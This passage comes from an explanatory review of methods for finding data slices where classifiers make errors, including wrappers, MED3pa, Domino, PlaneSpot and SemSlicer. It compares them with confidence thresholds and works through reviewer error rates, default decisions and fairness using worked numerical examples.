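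Here the leaves are large enough for the two parts of the score to be meaningful. The network was wrong about 0.66% of the events. Dividing the best version's unspecificity, 0.00374, by this error rate gives 0.57, so the average error lies in a leaf where 57% of the predictions are right and 43% are wrong. Reviewers who checked such leaves would find far more errors than if they checked events at random.

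A confidence threshold might find the same errors as the leaves. Jöckel and colleagues chose marker brightness as a factor because they expected cells with intermediate values to be harder to classify than cells with very low or high ones. A network is likely to be less confident about cells with intermediate values too. The study compares versions of the wrapper with each other but not with the networks' own probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the leaves found errors that confidence would miss.

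The wrapper's estimates also give a range for the number of cells of each type. If u is the bound on an event's error probability, the lower limit for lymphocytes is the sum of 1 − u over the events the network classifies as lymphocytes. The upper limit is the number of those events plus the sum of u over the others. For example, if the network classifies 600 of 1,000 events as lymphocytes, with u = 0.02 for these and 0.03 for the rest, the range is 588 to 612.

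The ranges were usually wider for donors whose cells the network had miscounted, and most included the true count. In one blood sample the network made real mistakes and the range was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that this is because events from one donor aren't independent, while the bounds assume that they are. If a leaf has 40 errors among 2,000 events, all from one donor, the formula gives a bound of 2.9%. But the data contain one unusual donor in 33, and by the same formula up to 18% of donors could be like that one. A lender with several loans per customer would have the same problem, as would anyone using consecutive frames from a video.

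### MED3pa: confidence by patient and by profile

*Predictive Performance Precision Analysis in Medicine* (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026) presents MED3pa, a method that calculates confidence in three ways. According to the MED3pa documentation, a regression model, such as a random forest, first estimates confidence for each patient. A decision tree then estimates confidence for slices called profiles, which are groups of patients with shared attributes. The third version combines the two estimates, and MED3pa uses it to find profiles in which the classifier may fail.

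The estimate for each patient can differ between two people in the same profile, but it comes from a forest, so it is hard to see how it was produced. The profile's estimate is easier to interpret, but every member gets the same one. MED3pa fits these estimates after the classifier has been trained, and the example published with MEDomicsLab's *MED3pa* package supplies patients' features, their true outcomes and the trained model. MED3pa therefore requires more access than a wrapper, which can work from a stored list of predictions.

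The results are presented as a curve that plots a measure of performance against the share of patients for whom the model gives a prediction, which is called coverage in the literature on abstaining classifiers. The study used four datasets. According to the code repository of MEDomicsLab, the group behind the method, one is simulated, two are the public hospital databases eICU and MIMIC-IV, with death in hospital as the outcome, and the fourth is a private dataset on death within a year.

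In a test on patients from the same source as the training data, keeping the 93% of predictions with the highest confidence improved sensitivity by 14.3% and AUROC by 5.1%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies. The abstract doesn't specify whether these gains are percentage points, which would raise a sensitivity of 0.50 to 0.643, or relative increases, which would raise it to 0.572. It also doesn't attribute the result to one of the three versions, so it gives no evidence that profiles improve on the estimate for each patient.

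On either reading, the 7% of patients set aside included many whom the model got wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model identifies 50 of them. Setting aside 70 patients, none of them among those 50, would raise sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.643 if about 22 of the 70 were missed deaths, or to 0.572 if about 13 were. Missed deaths would then make up about 31% or 19% of the patients set aside, compared with 5% of all patients.

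An ordinary threshold would probably raise sensitivity too, because it sets aside mostly high-risk patients when death is rare. The result for AUC is more encouraging, because AUC fell in the study by Lechuga López and colleagues after a threshold removed the least certain patients. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so profiles may not explain the difference.

Profiles may help more when the population changes. *Diagnosing Low-Confidence Patient Profiles via Localized Harmful Covariate Shift Detection*, a follow-up study, uses MED3pa to find profiles with low confidence, then tests each one for a change in patients' features that harms the model's predictions. The researchers altered data from MIMIC-IV in three ways. A change in patients' ages was undetectable in the whole population but detectable in specific profiles. Changes related to sex and race were detected so widely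 that the profiles gave little help in finding the patients most affected. A confidence threshold alone wouldn't locate any of these changes, though this is a different task from catching more errors within a budget.

### Testing whether slices add to confidence

The studies of combined methods do not compare them with a rule based on the model's own confidence, which would be the most practical comparison. The wrapper studies of 2022 and 2023 include no such rule, and the main result of MED3pa compares keeping 93% of patients with keeping all of them.

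A fair test would fit four rules on the same build data and apply them to the same evaluation data with the same budget. The rules would be a single confidence threshold, a threshold that varies by slice, slices alone, and a second model like the one in Rabanser and Papernot's test, with the classifier's confidence as an extra input. If the second model caught many more errors than the single threshold, and the thresholds that vary by slice caught nearly as many as the model, a team could use those thresholds to get most of the benefit from a rule that people can read.

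The labels used to fit the second, third and fourth rules could also have been used to train the classifier. The test should therefore include a fifth rule, a single threshold on a classifier trained with those extra cases, and count the errors each system leaves after review. For a team with few labelled cases, training a better classifier might help more than any of the slices.

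## What a reviewer can do with a slice

Catching errors is useful only if someone acts on the flagged cases. A team can study them to diagnose the model, send them to a person, or apply a default decision to them. A readable condition helps most with diagnosis, while a confidence score is often enough for the other two uses.

### Diagnosing the model

A slice such as "age 60 or over" can help a developer decide what to change to improve a model. The training data may include too few older applicants, or one of the features may mean something different for them. The developer can also share the slice's description with colleagues, who can collect more such cases or delay using the model on them. Ackerman and colleagues suggest applying SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from its features, to find which features in a slice's definition are most responsible for the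 errors.

A list of low-confidence cases doesn't show what the cases have in common, but it is enough when the remedy doesn't depend on that. A team that can afford to label 500 more training cases, for example, can choose the 500 the model is least confident about.

### Sending cases to a person

Reviewers need the details of each case, but they can judge it without knowing which rule flagged it. So a threshold is the better choice for routing if it catches more errors within the budget. A slice can still help a manager assign cases, for example by sending self-employed applicants to a loan officer who knows their accounts. Reviewers can also use the slice to decide which details to check first.

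How much routing helps depends on the reviewer as well as the rule. In the made-up set of 1,000 cases with 50 errors, the rule for a 10% budget flags 99 cases, 21 of them errors, so a perfect reviewer would still leave the other 29 errors uncorrected.

Now suppose there are two labels and the reviewer is wrong about 10% of cases, whether or not the model was right. On average, she misses 2.1 of the 21 errors and overturns 7.8 of the 78 correct predictions. That leaves 29 + 2.1 + 7.8 = 38.9 errors, so her work removes 11.1 errors instead of 21.

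| Cases reviewed | Errors left, perfect reviewer | Errors left, reviewer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 37 flagged (5% budget) | 37 | 40.7 |
| 99 flagged (10% budget) | 29 | 38.9 |
| 99 drawn at random | 45 | 55 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

If n flagged cases contain m errors and the reviewer's error rate is q, review replaces m errors with qn. It helps only if the model's error rate among the flagged cases, m/n, is higher than q. This reviewer makes twice as many mistakes as the model over all 1,000 cases, so reviewing a random sample does harm, but she improves on the model in the flagged sets.

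The larger budget also looks less attractive once the reviewer's own errors are counted. Its 62 extra cases contain 8 errors, but she makes 6.2 of her own, so reviewing them removes only 1.8. That is about 34 reviews for each error avoided, compared with nearly eight for a perfect reviewer. If her error rate were above 12.9%, reviewing the smaller flagged set would leave fewer errors than reviewing the larger one.

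Even these figures may be optimistic, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. At the larger budget, a reviewer who is wrong on 25% of the flagged cases would turn 21 errors into almost 25. So a team should measure how often its reviewers are wrong on a slice before routing it to them.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) takes this approach. Its method searches for regions of the data where people and an AI system differ in accuracy, describes them in words and uses the descriptions to teach people when to rely on the system. The paper also cites several studies in which people working with an AI did no better than the more accurate of the two alone. In the toy example, routing at the larger budget gives an accuracy of 96.1%, above both the model's 95% and the reviewer's 90%. Real teams might miss this gain in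 part because reviewers who see the model's prediction may simply accept it. If the reviewer in the example did so in half of the flagged cases, she would remove about 5.6 errors instead of 11.1.

### Applying a default decision

A default decision gives every flagged case the same label, or applies a simple if-then rule, without a reviewer. But a high error rate in a slice doesn't mean that a default would do better. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of the 60 loan applicants in a slice. If 12 of the 60 fail to repay, predicting "repaid" for everyone makes 12 errors, fewer than the model. If 26 fail to repay, it makes 26 errors, more than the model. A constant label beats the model only if that label's share of the slice is higher than the model's accuracy there.

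A team may accept more errors if they are less harmful. For example, a bank might hold doubtful card payments because an unnecessary delay costs it less than fraud. A confidence score is enough for this, since the bank can require higher confidence before letting a payment through. The bank needs a slice when the model is confidently wrong about a group of payments, because those would still pass the higher threshold. A slice defined by a readable condition also lets people outside the data team see in advance whose payments will be held, and object.

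### Readable and understood

Much of the case for slices depends on people drawing the right conclusion from a description they can read. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using images, for which the reader has to supply the description.

Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, then grouped photographs in which the network often failed to detect the object. Unlike Domino, PlaneSpot clusters images by the network's internal representation and its confidence. As a baseline, they used random samples of the network's errors.

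Fifteen computer science students each saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups. For each group, they wrote a description of where the network did badly, marked the photographs that fitted it and rated how hard it was to write. Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description, including ones the network got right. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to test.

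| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors are probably too small, because the 136 descriptions came from only 15 people and several were of the same group of photographs. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that Domino helped. About half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's groups would have led a developer to pursue a weakness that didn't exist or was smaller than 20 points.

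Participants found the groups from both programs easier to describe than random errors, but ease was a poor guide to correctness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the programs' groups. The three people shown each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups and three different descriptions for 30%.

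The disagreement matters less for tabular data, because everyone who reads "age 33 to 64 and 41 or more hours a week" can pick out the same people. Readers may still disagree about why the model makes errors on this group, with one blaming long hours and another a particular occupation.

### Checking everyone who fits the description

A group of photographs can mislead because it may leave out similar photographs on which the model did well. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of stop signs in snow, and the model detects the sign in 140 of them, the same 70% as in other weather. A program that looks for errors might return 20 of the 200, including 15 that the model missed. Anyone who sees only those 20 will conclude that the model fails in snow. All 20 do show snow, but the model does no worse on snowy photographs as a whole.

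Slices of a table largely avoid the completeness problem. The condition determines who belongs to the slice, so the error rate covers every case in the build data that meets the condition, including those the classifier predicted correctly. The problem returns if a reader broadens the condition, for example from "41 or more hours a week" to "people with demanding jobs", or if the build data leave out some of the people who meet it, such as rejected loan applicants.

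For text, a reviewer can check a description against all the data with SemSlicer, a program for "semantic slicing" presented in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The user enters a phrase such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into a yes/no question about whether a text is related to that phrase. A strong language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, answers the question for eight example texts. A smaller model then uses those examples to answer it for every text in the dataset. SemSlicer can include a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia, which a keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss.

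Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. The best fully automatic version had an average F1 score of 0.716, and having a person edit the instructions raised this to 0.759. The automatic version found all seven slices on which the classifiers under test did significantly worse than average, and raised one false alarm. It took about 15 minutes to label 6,000 comments for one slice, at an estimated cost of $1.70, compared with $432 for paid annotators.

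The results suggest that a rough slice can reveal a large weakness but may hide a small one. If a classifier's error rate is 30% on the true slice and 10% elsewhere, and half of the retrieved texts don't belong, the measured rate is only 20%. Wrongly included or omitted texts can also exaggerate a weakness. In the false alarm, which concerned comments about gay people, the classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice and 63.8% on SemSlicer's version. Newer language models would probably label the texts more accurately than the ones Yang and colleagues used.

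However, no program can determine what the user meant. In a case study with a single researcher, SemSlicer's slice for "gender" included many texts that merely contained words such as "he" or "she". After reading them, the researcher realised they wanted a slice about imbalances of power, and a second run produced a slice they mostly agreed with.

Some later methods also check correct predictions. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding errors in object detection, scores how well each object fits a proposed description, whether or not the model got it right. It accepts the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. Other methods still look mainly for groups of similar examples. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a method that looks for slices as coherent as possible "for convenience of interpretation", and Konforti and colleagues judge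 CB-SLICE partly by whether each of its clusters contains a single known type of failure. Given the results of Johnson and colleagues, neither property can replace a test on all the examples that fit the description.

### People who guide the search

A reviewer can also help define a slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few examples that someone has marked as inside or outside a slice. A small classifier learns from them to recognise other members. It then selects an example for the reviewer to judge, learns from the answer, and repeats this until the reviewer has judged a set number of examples.

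Asking about the examples whose slice membership was most uncertain worked best. This uses low confidence to help define the slice, rather than as an alternative to slices. On several slices of a dataset of toxic comments, this approach was nearly as accurate as training on all the membership labels, but used only 2 to 10% of them. For the "disagree" slice, a neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels.

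The saving depended on the slice. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, which often contain telltale words. Accuracy on some slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Accuracy is also hard to interpret for a small group, because if a fifth of the comments belonged to a slice, always answering "no" would be 80% accurate. The slices were categories that people had already defined, and existing labels supplied the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn a known group from few labels, but not that people would find new weaknesses this way.

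Recent evidence on people who review a tabular classifier's individual predictions is hard to find. The closest study from 2025 is about developers. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) gave 13 data scientists an interactive tool for finding slices in a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. In one task, the participants looked for groups in which a model predicting satisfaction exceeded its average error rate of 4.8%.

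Eight participants noticed that the model often misjudged passengers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and seven noticed the same for passengers who gave several neutral ratings. Four found conditions based on "neutral" ratings hard to act on, and five wondered whether some patterns were due to chance. One participant realised from a map of the slices that the selected groups still left out many of the errors.

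These observations show that data scientists can use readable slices to explore a model. But Sivaraman and colleagues did not compare Divisi with another tool or test whether the participants' findings led to a better model. Neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues addresses whether a slice description helps a loan officer or a doctor correct more predictions. This question matters for methods such as MED3pa, whose patient profiles are meant for clinical use.

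### Where errors occur and why

One objection to using slices for diagnosis is that they show where a model fails but not why. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge this when they say a model may have trouble with people over 60 "perhaps due to correlated features". This invented table shows how correlated features could cause such trouble among 1,000 applicants.

| | With pension income | Without pension income |
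|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 20 errors in 80 cases | 1 error in 20 cases |
| Under 60 | 5 errors in 20 cases | 44 errors in 880 cases |

The model is wrong about 21% of the older applicants and only 5% of the younger ones, so a search would probably report the slice "age 60 or over". But its error rate is 25% for applicants with a pension and 5% for those without one, whatever their age. A developer who saw only the age slice might collect more data on older people, when the problem is how the model handles pensions. Comparing error rates within each column shows this, if the data include pension income.

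Even "pension income" doesn't explain the errors. The income column might record pensions after tax and wages before tax, or the training data might contain too few pensioners. To test either explanation, the developer has to correct the column or add more pensioners, retrain the model and check whether the error rate falls on new cases. The slice makes this test possible by defining the group whose error rate should fall.

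*HiBug2* (2025) describes an image classifier that was trained further to fix its errors on a slice of white, sitting teddy bears. It became more accurate on that slice and on others that overlapped with it. This result covers only one slice, and Johnson and colleagues warn that work on one group can make a model worse for others, so the team should also measure accuracy outside the slice.

The cause of an error hardly matters for routing, because a reviewer can correct the error without knowing why the model made it. The objection therefore limits what a developer can conclude from a slice, but it is no reason to prefer a confidence score, which reveals even less about the cause.

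### Rules that single out a group

The second objection is that a rule that flags everyone aged 60 or over is unfair, because it treats people differently by age. In the example above, the rule sends 100 applicants to review, including 79 whom the model had classified correctly. If review takes three days, all 100 wait that long. A rule can use race in the same way, and one of Ackerman and colleagues' examples is a slice defined by race and years of work experience.

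Leaving age out of the search may change little. A rule that flags pension income instead would still send 80 of the 100 older applicants to review, but only 20 of the 900 younger ones. A confidence threshold doesn't avoid the problem either, because if the model has lower confidence in its predictions for older people, the threshold will flag them more often without mentioning age. Anyone can see what the slice rule does, but a team using a threshold has to count the flagged cases in each group to find out. The team should do this count for both kinds of rule.

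Review can also benefit the group it singles out. Without it, 21% of the older applicants get a wrong prediction. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time would reduce that to 10%, which may be worth a short delay. This argument is much weaker for default decisions, such as refusing everyone over 60 because the model is unreliable for them. That would penalize the whole group for the model's weakness without anyone looking at their applications. Whether the law permits selecting a group for review or refusing it by default depends on the country and the kind of decision.

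A separate confidence threshold inside the slice would spare some older applicants the wait, provided that confidence still separates errors from correct predictions there.
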